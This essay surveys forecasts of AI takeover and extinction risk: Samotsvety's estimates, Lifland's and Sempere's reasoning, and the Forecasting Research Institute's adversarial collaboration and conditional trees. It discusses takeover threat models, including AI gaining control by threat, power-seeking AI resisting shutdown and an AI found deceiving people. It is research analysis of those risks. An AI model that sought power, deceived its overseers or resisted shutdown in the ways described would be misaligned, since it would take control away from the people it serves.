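In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND should have studied whether AI could take control, rather than whether it could kill everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country they want to rule. The Netherlands, a nation of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control this way could later cause extinction by any method, without hurrying. The Observatory also saw no reason why a system far cleverer than RAND's researchers would limit itself to the three methods they had studied.

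The main point is sound, and it greatly weakens the argument from remote villages. People in Papua New Guinea might survive the first attack, but that wouldn't help them regain control of the rest of the world. The Dutch example is less convincing evidence that takeover would be easy, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities. An AI would first need a comparable way to threaten people, and the arguments about safeguards, physical reach and rival systems are about whether it could get one.

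In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and works out how often they ended badly. Depending on the group and the method of averaging, the probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%.

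The estimated risk of extinction depends mostly on which comparison a forecaster chooses. The highest estimate for a known threat to humanity, such as an asteroid or an engineered disease, is 0.056%. By contrast, up to 67% of large animal species died out after humans arrived. Comparing AI to an asteroid leaves out AI's potential ability to plan. The comparison with large animals is closer to what the concerned participants have in mind, but those animals couldn't pass laws, inspect factories or switch off their rivals.

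AI fits more naturally among earlier inventions that seemed threatening, but none of those has caused extinction, so any estimate of the risk depends on an assumption. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that starts with a weak guess and updates it on the evidence. After n inventions without an extinction, the formula puts the risk from the next one at 0.5/(n + 1). Counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%, while grouping them into seven broad kinds gives about 6%. The method of counting alone therefore changes the estimate tenfold, which is more than the gap between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts on extinction.

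In these comparisons, new powers take over resources much more often than they exterminate the previous holders, which supports the Observatory's point. But the figures for control don't translate directly into a probability of disempowerment. An expected share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI ends up controlling everything, or a certainty that AI will control a fifth of the world's resources and people will keep the rest.

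## Samotsvety's estimates and the reasoning behind them

In September 2022 Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with excellent records, including Lifland, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The tournament's superforecasters, who finished a month later, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Part of this 66-fold gap exists because takeover and extinction are different outcomes, but a large gap remains on more closely matched questions.

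### The team and its record

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland began forecasting together on CSET-Foretell, a public platform later renamed INFER. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, they won its team contest in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 the team scored −3.26 (lower is better), compared with −0.89 for the runner-up and −0.27 for the platform's "Pro Forecasters". Most of the forecasters who joined later had built their track records on Good Judgment's public site, where the team members who report a Brier score beat the median by 18% to 37%.

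Samotsvety's team page lists 8 of its 16 members as superforecasters, including 4 of the 11 who answered the AI survey, though some of those 4 may have earned the title after answering.

On its home page, Samotsvety quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if tournaments exist to find out whom to trust, "the science has spoken". But the team notes that its record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. Like the superforecasters' record, it is therefore limited evidence of accuracy on questions about 2100.

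Lifland is fairly confident that Samotsvety is better than superforecasters in general. One of his examples is that a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while he put it at 55%. Another forecaster replied that anyone who looks can find a few bad misses by a good group. A fair comparison, the forecaster added, would fix the list of questions in advance, but nobody seems to have run one.

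### The 2022 survey

Before the survey, the team had discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Most members had read it, and those short of time had skimmed it or watched a talk. About five had some expertise in AI. Almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Lifland had expected more scepticism.

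He then surveyed 11 members, including himself. He also separately pooled the answers of the five who had not been highly engaged in the effective altruism movement before joining, to check how much the movement had influenced the results.

| Question | All 11 | The five less engaged | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
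| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |

The FTX Foundation's three questions about AGI included futures in which some other catastrophe comes first, which the first two questions excluded. If transformative AI and AGI are roughly the same milestone, the drop from 81% to 73% implies about a one-in-ten chance that another catastrophe happens beforehand.

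The lowest of the 11 answers on takeover was 3%, which is more than the 2.13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave to AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Lifland's pooling method, which drops the highest and lowest answers, therefore doesn't explain why the takeover figure is high.

The survey had no question on how likely a takeover would be once transformative AI existed, but the answers imply a rough figure. If a takeover requires transformative AI, dividing the team's 25% for takeover by its 81% for transformative AI gives 31%. For the five less engaged members, the same calculation is 14% divided by 86%, or 16%. These five thought transformative AI slightly more likely than the whole team did, so their lower takeover estimate comes entirely from what they expected to happen afterwards. Ignoring the answers that Lifland dropped, the pooled odds imply that the other six put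 takeover at about 38% and transformative AI at about 76%, which gives about a 50% chance of takeover once such AI existed.

The direct answers about AGI, 38% and 23%, are both seven percentage points higher than these derived figures. The direct answers should be somewhat higher, because they have no deadline and cover any existential catastrophe from AI, including one caused by misuse. Lifland gave some weight to misuse but more to takeover. AGI before 2070 would also leave less time to prepare than AGI in the 2090s.

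### Lifland's argument for 35%

The team published no shared reasons for its numbers because members didn't have time to write them. Lifland had given his own reasons a little earlier, in a review of *What We Owe the Future*. In that book, the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%, which Lifland thought was far too low. Lifland worked through Carlsmith's six premises again with a deadline of 2100 instead of 2070. The table shows his numbers beside the Good Judgment panel's medians for 2070.

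| Premise | Lifland | Panel | Lifland's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 80% | Even a very conservative estimate of the computing power needed gives even odds by 2100 |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | The more general and agent-like AI systems become, the more useful they have been |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 58% | Controlling something much more capable than yourself is like a child hiring an adult to run their company |
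| High-impact failures | 90% | 25% | If one developer deploys a dangerous system, others probably will too, and the systems will keep improving |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 5% | Few levels of ability would allow a trillion dollars of damage but not a takeover |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Most goals an AI might have would produce a future with almost nothing people value |

Lifland's numbers multiply to 35%. He first published 40%, having made a mistake in the multiplication.

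The product of Lifland's stage estimates is about 167 times the panel's, although the two agree almost exactly that people will be able to build these systems and will want to. The later deadline can't explain much of the gap, since the panel already gives an 80% chance that building them will be possible by 2070. Disempowerment alone accounts for just over half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Lifland puts the combined probability of high-impact failures and disempowerment at 72%, while the panel puts it at 1.25%.

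Those two numbers rest heavily on Soares's claim that there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do great damage but not take over. Lifland was also persuaded by Soares's view that developers under pressure to release a system would convince themselves it looked safe. Soares expected the world to handle AI as clumsily as it had handled COVID. Lifland had some hope that a large warning would make people take the danger seriously, or that killing everyone would turn out to be really hard. The argument is coherent, but nobody has yet observed an AI close to that range of ability.

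Lifland was unsure of his 35% estimate and thought he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more reflection. Even 10% would be ten times the panel's direct estimate of 1%. He also said that his teammates' answers in the discussion of Carlsmith's report had somewhat affected his view, so his 35% and the team's 25% aren't independent evidence.

### Sempere's argument for lower numbers

Sempere is uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, because he thinks the case for them relies on long chains of reasoning with concepts that don't quite fit. Many of the arguments he first absorbed were about idealised reasoning machines imagined before deep learning became dominant. Some still apply to today's systems, but he isn't sure which. He illustrates the imperfect fit with a tax on land values, which in theory distorts no one's decisions. In practice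 someone has to measure the value of the land, and that step may cause problems.

He also objects to arguments "in the limit". He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but thinks we can infer little from this about the systems of a particular decade. The dangers may first appear in a milder form that people can learn to handle. An AI could also meet someone's definition of AGI and still change the world only about as much as electricity did.

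Sempere gives most weight to a selection effect in who develops the arguments. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks it is nonsense usually moves on, while someone who finds it convincing may spend years improving it. Newcomers therefore hear polished arguments for AI risk and improvised ones against it, regardless of which side is right. A teammate he quotes compares this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics. Sempere also noticed that people's estimates tend to rise when they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, which he takes as a sign of social pressure.

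Bensinger, who had objected to Carlsmith's total, replied that this matters less now that people have argued about AI risk for so long. Unequal effort could easily hide one side's tenth-best argument, but it is less likely to hide something important after people have made a thousand arguments. He also thought deep learning made the danger worse, because developers can't see how their systems reach decisions. His reply is weaker on the point about who stays in the debate, because the people most likely to find a decisive objection still have the least reason to spend years writing it up.

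Selection of this kind is a good reason to lower an estimate, but it doesn't show how much to lower it. Sempere's own estimates were about 40% for the timelines premise and about 10% for catastrophe by 2070, which implies roughly a 25% chance of catastrophe if people can build such systems. He gave the technology half the probability of arriving that the Good Judgment panel did, but his estimate of the overall risk was ten times the panel's direct estimate.

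### Later forecasts

At the request of the research group Epoch AI, eight Samotsvety members met in January 2023 to update their forecasts of when AGI would arrive. They defined AGI using a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to identify the machine, and the human competitors have above-average knowledge and can consult experts. Samotsvety (2023) reported average probabilities of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which each member gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2034 to 2060, with an average of 2041.

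In September 2022, the team gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. Four months later, it gave about even odds by 2041. It described its 2022 figures as "a bit lower", which understates the change, though the different definition may explain some of it. Members said they had thought more about the question and had spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems. Some still gave weight to general formulas based on how long people have tried to build AGI without success, but the team as a whole had moved towards picturing AI progress year by year and asking what might slow it down, such as a war over Taiwan. It thought AGI by 2030 would be about a fifth more likely without such a war.

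Epoch AI rated this the best of the judgment-based forecasts in its review. None of the forecast dates had passed yet, so the rating reflects how convincing Epoch's staff found the forecast rather than its accuracy.

Hadshar compares these timelines with the tournament's. For AGI by 2030, Samotsvety gave 31%, while the tournament's superforecasters, who were asked whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, gave about 1%. The figures are 63% and 21% for 2050, and 81% and 75% for 2100. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT's release and Samotsvety answered afterwards, which probably widened the gap for 2030. Because the two groups nearly agree about 2100, differing AGI timelines can't explain much of their disagreement over the risk by then.

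In October 2024 Samotsvety asked its members for the probability that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. The six who answered gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Combining their answers by the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.7%, while the ordinary average would be 17%. The estimates for war (23%), natural pandemics (22%) and "the unexpected" (21%) were all well above the one for AI.

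One member forecast in stages, first giving artificial superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. They put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which gives an overall chance of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, matching the highest answer. They counted wars fought with AI as well as misuse and takeover. Another member wrote that their estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about polling themselves and taking the geometric average, which would be 2%. A third wrote only that superintelligence was coming soon and was quite dangerous.

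The 10% therefore doesn't measure the risk of takeover well. It excludes a takeover that killed few people. It might also include a conventional war fought with AI-guided weapons, though members weren't sure whether that should count. Biological weapons designed with AI probably add little to the estimate, because an attack with them would also count under biological weapons, to which the team gave only 2.2%.

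Members have since published forecasts elsewhere. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Lifland and Kokotajlo, reported in 2026 that both had shortened their timelines. Both forecast when a leading company would rather keep its AI than all its human software engineers. Within three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

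Sempere and several teammates now forecast for Sentinel, a group that searches millions of news items a week for early signs of global catastrophe. In May 2026 Sentinel gave a 21% chance that the United States and China would publicly announce shared commitments or rules on AI before 2027. Sceptics hope that governments will respond to danger in time, and such an agreement would be only a small part of that response.

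### Why the numbers are so much higher

The fairest comparison between the groups uses the questions that assume AGI by 2070.

| Group | Outcome, given AGI by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction by 2200 | 3% |
| Tournament AI experts | Human extinction by 2200 | 7% |
| Good Judgment panel | Loss of control over AGI ruins humanity's future by 2200 | 6% |
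| Samotsvety, the five less engaged | Existential catastrophe from AI | 23% |
| Samotsvety, all 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 38% |

The panel and Samotsvety answered similar questions, since both counted disasters short of extinction. Samotsvety's 38% also includes misuse, but if most of it is takeover, as it was for Lifland, its takeover estimate is still several times the panel's figure. Samotsvety gave no probability of AGI by 2070, but a straight line between its 2022 figures for 2042 and 2100 gives about 52%, compared with the panel's 40%. Multiplying each group's probability of AGI by its estimate of the risk given AGI produces an overall risk of about 20% for Samotsvety and 2.4% for the panel. On a logarithmic scale, nearly nine tenths of that gap comes from what the forecasters expected after AGI arrived, and the rest comes from Samotsvety expecting AGI sooner.

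Selection explains some of the gap with the panel. Six of Samotsvety's 11 respondents were highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, whereas only 9% of the tournament's superforecasters had even attended one of the movement's meetups. Excluding those six lowers the team's figure from 38% to 23%, which closes nearly half of the gap in percentage points, or just over a quarter on a logarithmic scale. Excluding them may not remove all of the movement's influence, because the other five had spent weeks discussing Carlsmith's report with their teammates, and several had become more involved in the movement since joining.

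Lifland puts more weight on time spent thinking about AI. When he ranked whose forecasts of AI catastrophe to trust, he put people with good judgment who have studied the question at length, such as Cotra and Carlsmith, first. He put Samotsvety second, superforecasters third, and AI specialists with good judgment who have given the question little time fourth, though he was least sure about the specialists. He admitted he was biased about Samotsvety, his own team. A superforecaster who replied to him agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to study every question deeply.

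That may well be true of the tournament, where people had 59 questions to think about. It fits the Good Judgment panel less well, because its original members had each reviewed Carlsmith's report and about half counted as AI experts. Lifland's ranking is also open to Sempere's objection, because the people who spend years studying AI catastrophe are mostly those who found the arguments convincing at the start.

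A better explanation is how much each group trusted theory. Lifland's high numbers for the later premises come from arguments about what very capable systems would do. The sceptics in FRI's collaboration leaned more on the record of people noticing dangers, adapting and surviving. Sempere doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because he distrusts the theory about as much as the sceptics do, yet his 10% is still far above their numbers.

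Peer influence may explain some of the remaining difference in estimates. An estimate of 10% was sceptical within Samotsvety but would have been alarming on the Good Judgment panel. A commenter on Sempere's essay suspected that many people who say 5% mean only that they can't rule catastrophe out, and asked why they hadn't chosen 0.1%. If forecasters have little sense of the difference between those probabilities, they will tend to choose one that sounds reasonable to the people around them.

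## Eight weeks of structured argument between sceptics and concerned experts

If people's estimates drift towards those of their peers, several weeks of argument with well-informed opponents might shift them. FRI tried this in April and May 2023 by paying eleven sceptics and eleven people who were much more worried about AI to argue for eight weeks. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

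Researchers call this format an adversarial collaboration. The opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the journal version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### Who took part and what they did

All the sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. FRI chose people who had given good reasons for their forecasts and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people it expected to give a chance above 10%. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

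The two camps don't correspond exactly to superforecasters and experts, because several concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records on short-range questions. FRI sorted people by their views on AI, so the final medians of 0.12% and 20% are weak evidence of what superforecasters or experts in general believe. These medians differ by a factor of about 170, compared with a factor of eight for extinction in the tournament, which did not select people by their estimates.

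The preparation was one-sided. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other material that its staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. FRI asked everyone to work three to ten hours a week, and the median sceptic spent a total of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The study is therefore a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds after studying the case for AI risk at length than of whether concerned experts would after studying the case against it. Because staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested both the reading and many of the concerned participants, the sceptics may also have heard mainly one school of thought's case for AI risk.

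Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the final risk. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The project produced around 250 ideas for cruxes, but one of the best that would be resolved by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the camps' estimates on average.

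### What counted as a catastrophe

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse of the economy or population that begins before 2100 and lasts a million years.

Even careful forecasters found the definition hard to apply. One sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a disaster this century would count if it made extinction nearly certain in, say, 2120 or 2220. They then lowered it to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that world output below the definition's limit of $1 trillion a year would mean at least 85% of people had died. Their view of AI had also changed, but some of the movement came only from rereading the question.

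One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after the discussions made them think an AI might take over without killing everyone, at least for some time. A takeover that many people survive doesn't count towards the estimate. They gave that outcome 10%, so their combined estimate for the two outcomes was still about 65%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong found the focus on extinction misleading for a similar reason. They mostly shared the concerned group's estimates, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

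### Who moved, and why

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

In a group of eleven, the median is one person's answer. The concerned group's median fell only because the person in the middle went from 25% to 20%. That forecaster made the change because people had begun to take the risk more seriously than the forecaster had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to respond.

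No concerned participant raised their estimate. The three who cited the political and public response accounted for about 70% of the combined fall in individual estimates. Only the participant who had come to expect more survivors clearly credited the debate. The modest convergence is therefore poor evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone.

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%. That participant had become worried that conflict might break out during a period when AI systems had growing control over people but were not yet clearly superior. They also now thought it more likely that an AI would have no connection with people, or would pick up human aggression.

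Another sceptic had worked through a series of questions based on Carlsmith's premises and got a result about a hundred times lower than their direct estimate of 0.2%. They had been rounding the direct estimate up because 2100 was so far away and they disliked forecasts of 0%. They halved it to 0.1%, which was still about fifty times the result from the questions.

A third sceptic began at one in a hundred million. On a call, they said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that their current forecast must be too low. They were right, because a forecast should equal the average of what the forecaster expects to believe later. If it had an even chance of rising to one in a million and would otherwise stay the same, it should already be about one in two million. The sceptic multiplied their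 forecast by ten, and later by ten again, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The exact number of zeros seems to mean very little, as with the public's answers about extinction.

So little movement isn't unusual for this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies that showed when each side's theory held, but no study could show FRI's participants what would happen by 2100.

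### Whether they understood each other

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. At the end of the collaboration, FRI checked this by asking every participant for the three best arguments on each side.

The answers matched fairly well. Both camps listed the sceptics' arguments that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone would be difficult, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both also listed the concerned group's arguments about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to take risks, and *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which underlies Carlsmith's report.

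Each group's account of the other's case left out some arguments. The sceptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to be that dangerous, and that there was little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. Neither point is in the Forecasting Research Institute's list of what the concerned group thought the sceptics believed. The first argument in the concerned group's own list is that *survival* requires many things to go right, but a reader commenting on the institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary of the group's case doesn't mention it. This could be an important misunderstanding, since the argument reverses the sceptics' favourite one. But the entry in the list rests on one participant's three-word answer, so the sceptics may have left it out because few people had stressed it.

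Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and some participants said the other side had misunderstood them. Still, participants worked for a median of 80 hours, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much of the sceptics' disagreement.

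### What they expected powerful AI to do

Both sides expected very capable AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Participants then forecast what would follow, in a survey that one of them had suggested. The next table leaves out extinction and the loss of half the population. It measures well-being by how people in the median country rate their lives from 0 to 10.

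| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 4% | 2% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly for other reasons | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
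| No powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The concerned group gave a very happy world nearly three times the probability that the sceptics did, so general pessimism doesn't explain its high forecasts of extinction. It expected AI either to make life much better or to cause extinction. The sceptics thought it more likely that people would rate their lives about as they do now (the median country scored 5.7 in 2020–2022), or that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely.

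FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three sceptics said it would never happen. The median sceptic therefore expected AI to surpass people at nearly all valuable thinking this century, then take another 350 years to become dominant.

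To find out why, FRI studied the sceptics' written reasons and called three of them. They thought the remaining few per cent of tasks might include important ones that still needed people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI might run short of useful training data, though two said they would reconsider if AI could learn from the senses as people do. Others expected AI to remain a tool, or to merge gradually with people.

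That last possibility makes the 405-year gap hard to interpret. The LessWrong reader asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people followed AI advisers who truly served their interests, or slowly turned themselves into AIs. Two forecasters who answered differently could imagine the same future and give dates centuries apart. The groups' forecasts of economic growth are clearer evidence that they disagreed about speed. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. The lowest probability from anyone in the concerned group was 15%, higher than the sceptics' highest of 11.2%.

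### A thousand years of risk

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and well-being below 4 out of 10, if caused by AI or people using it.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
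| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years, which is the main lesson of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The sceptics' and concerned group's totals are similar, but the groups disagree greatly about what would go wrong. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' medians for the different kinds of extinction add up to about 0.06%, compared with 6.5% for very low well-being. The concerned group's figures are 15.5% for extinction and 3% for very low well-being. FRI asked about later periods only for all the outcomes together, so we can't tell how much of the sceptics' 30% total is extinction.

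The totals are also rough. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because medians can't be reliably added. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite no evidence of forecasting skill over periods longer than 25 years.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the sceptics as spreading the risk over the thousand years more evenly than the concerned group, but the sceptics' risk is still concentrated early. Their median forecasts imply about 10 percentage points per century before 2100, 12 in the next century and 2.4 per century after that. James, the sceptic who compared humanity to an immune system, said that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. A low forecast for 2100 can therefore come partly from a belief that the danger will arrive later.

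Participants could give a low forecast and still think the problem should not be ignored. Gus, another sceptic, considered a 1% risk high. One participant thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance.

### Different starting points

Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues consider whether the two sides disagree because they reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted predictions that depend on several steps of theory. Discussing thought experiments at college had made Gus wary of them, and Blake compared the concerned group's scenarios to the fears about the Y2K computer bug. The concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

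Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out humans, who had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

On the call in which they discussed safeguards, Wesley also tested how far Blake would trust humanity's record of survival. Wesley described aliens far more intelligent than humans who arrived and wanted to replace the oxygen in the air. If Blake would still trust that record, they disagreed about how hard people are to kill. If Blake would be terrified, they needed to discuss whether AI would be like the aliens. Wesley then asked whether Blake expected very capable AI to be harmless or just didn't expect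 it this century. Blake thought either was possible.

New facts can still change these starting points. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* in wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody knew whether the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects or only on AI. Another thought the burden of proof could explain the pattern. A sceptic only has to point out that no one has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, while someone who expects that to change has to explain how, which usually takes several steps.

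The second objection is persuasive, because the concerned participants didn't seem especially fond of long arguments. Stella listed the poor record of such arguments among the sceptics' best points. Wesley thought the basic case was short: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Repeating the exercise on a subject where historical precedent supports the worried side would help distinguish the two explanations.

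A superforecaster in the same discussion accepted the point about the burden of proof but didn't think it helped the concerned side. They said long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade careful people after many hours probably isn't an exception. A participant in the study replied that FRI had chosen those people because they disagreed. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics still thought it was informative that the sceptics hadn't changed their minds, since longer study could have exposed flaws in their early thinking. The superforecaster added that the tournament's superforecasters, who hadn't been chosen for their scepticism, hadn't changed their minds either.

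But many people in the tournament barely discussed AI, and those who studied it at length in the collaboration were sceptics from the start. Neither study therefore shows what a typical group of superforecasters would think after 80 hours on the subject. The Good Judgment panel comes closer, and its direct estimate did rise between rounds, though not necessarily because of the arguments.

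## Conditional trees and the warning signs each group would heed

In its conditional trees project, FRI looked for cruxes by interviewing people one at a time, whereas the participants in the collaboration looked for them by arguing. FRI then asked superforecasters and concerned experts how much each suggested event would change their estimate of the risk. Whether anyone builds AGI that people can trust scored highest among the experts, and AI killing a million people while the world fails to respond scored highest among the superforecasters. But so few people answered that one person's answer can decide where a question ranks.

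### From an interview to a question

A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome, here extinction caused by AI by 2100, and links it to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best idea and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They then did the same for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

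Most of the ideas were too vague to forecast. One expert suggested a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of their lives and the response is inadequate. FRI's question writers dropped the inadequate response and replaced the rest with five thresholds, and AI systems would only have to cross one by 2030. Two examples are freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year and stopping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Another question will resolve as yes if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that an APS system exists.

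The interviews produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to rate carefully, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. Five of FRI's staff and collaborators, who knew the concerned experts' views well, guessed which questions those experts would find useful. FRI kept 11 questions and added two popular ones from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The guesses were poor. As a check, FRI had kept a question about AI systems buying goods on their own, picked at random from the low-rated half, and the concerned experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

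In the main survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions, estimating how likely an event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Their first answers were often inconsistent. For example, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% can't also think that a warning sign is 10% likely and would raise the risk to 2%, because that route alone contributes 0.2%. The survey flagged such answers and prompted them to revise. The experts had less time, so each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, and only four to six experts answered each question.

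### Familiar participants

All eight superforecasters had taken part in the tournament and then in the collaboration, as sceptics. FRI drew the 11 experts from its list of candidates for the collaboration, and many of them had been in its concerned group. The conditional trees therefore show the views of many of the same people in more detail, so agreement between the two studies adds little evidence about superforecasters or experts in general.

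On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. Every superforecaster gave 1% or less, and every expert gave 1% or more. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of being unworried about AI. Including some superforecasters who were worried about AI, or some experts who were not, would have helped to separate the two.

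### What would change each group's mind

The scores in the next table show how much respondents expected to learn about the risk from the answer to each question, as a percentage of the most they could learn from any question. A question would score 100% if its answer settled whether AI will cause extinction. The "change in risk" columns show the average factor by which respondents would multiply their estimate if the event happened.

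| Event and deadline | Superforecasters' score | Change in risk | Experts' score | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | ×23 | not asked | not asked |
| AI restricts many people's rights (2030) | 3.55% | ×13 | 1.26% | ×1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | ×2.5 | 0.64% | ×1.2 |
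| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI (2050) | 1.59% | ×2.4 | 3.00% | ×1.4 |
| Extinction-level pathogens are feasible (2030) | 1.37% | ×1.9 | 0.18% | ×0.8 |
| A leading company's AI is found to have deceived people (2030) | 0.98% | ×3.2 | 0.85% | ×1.1 |
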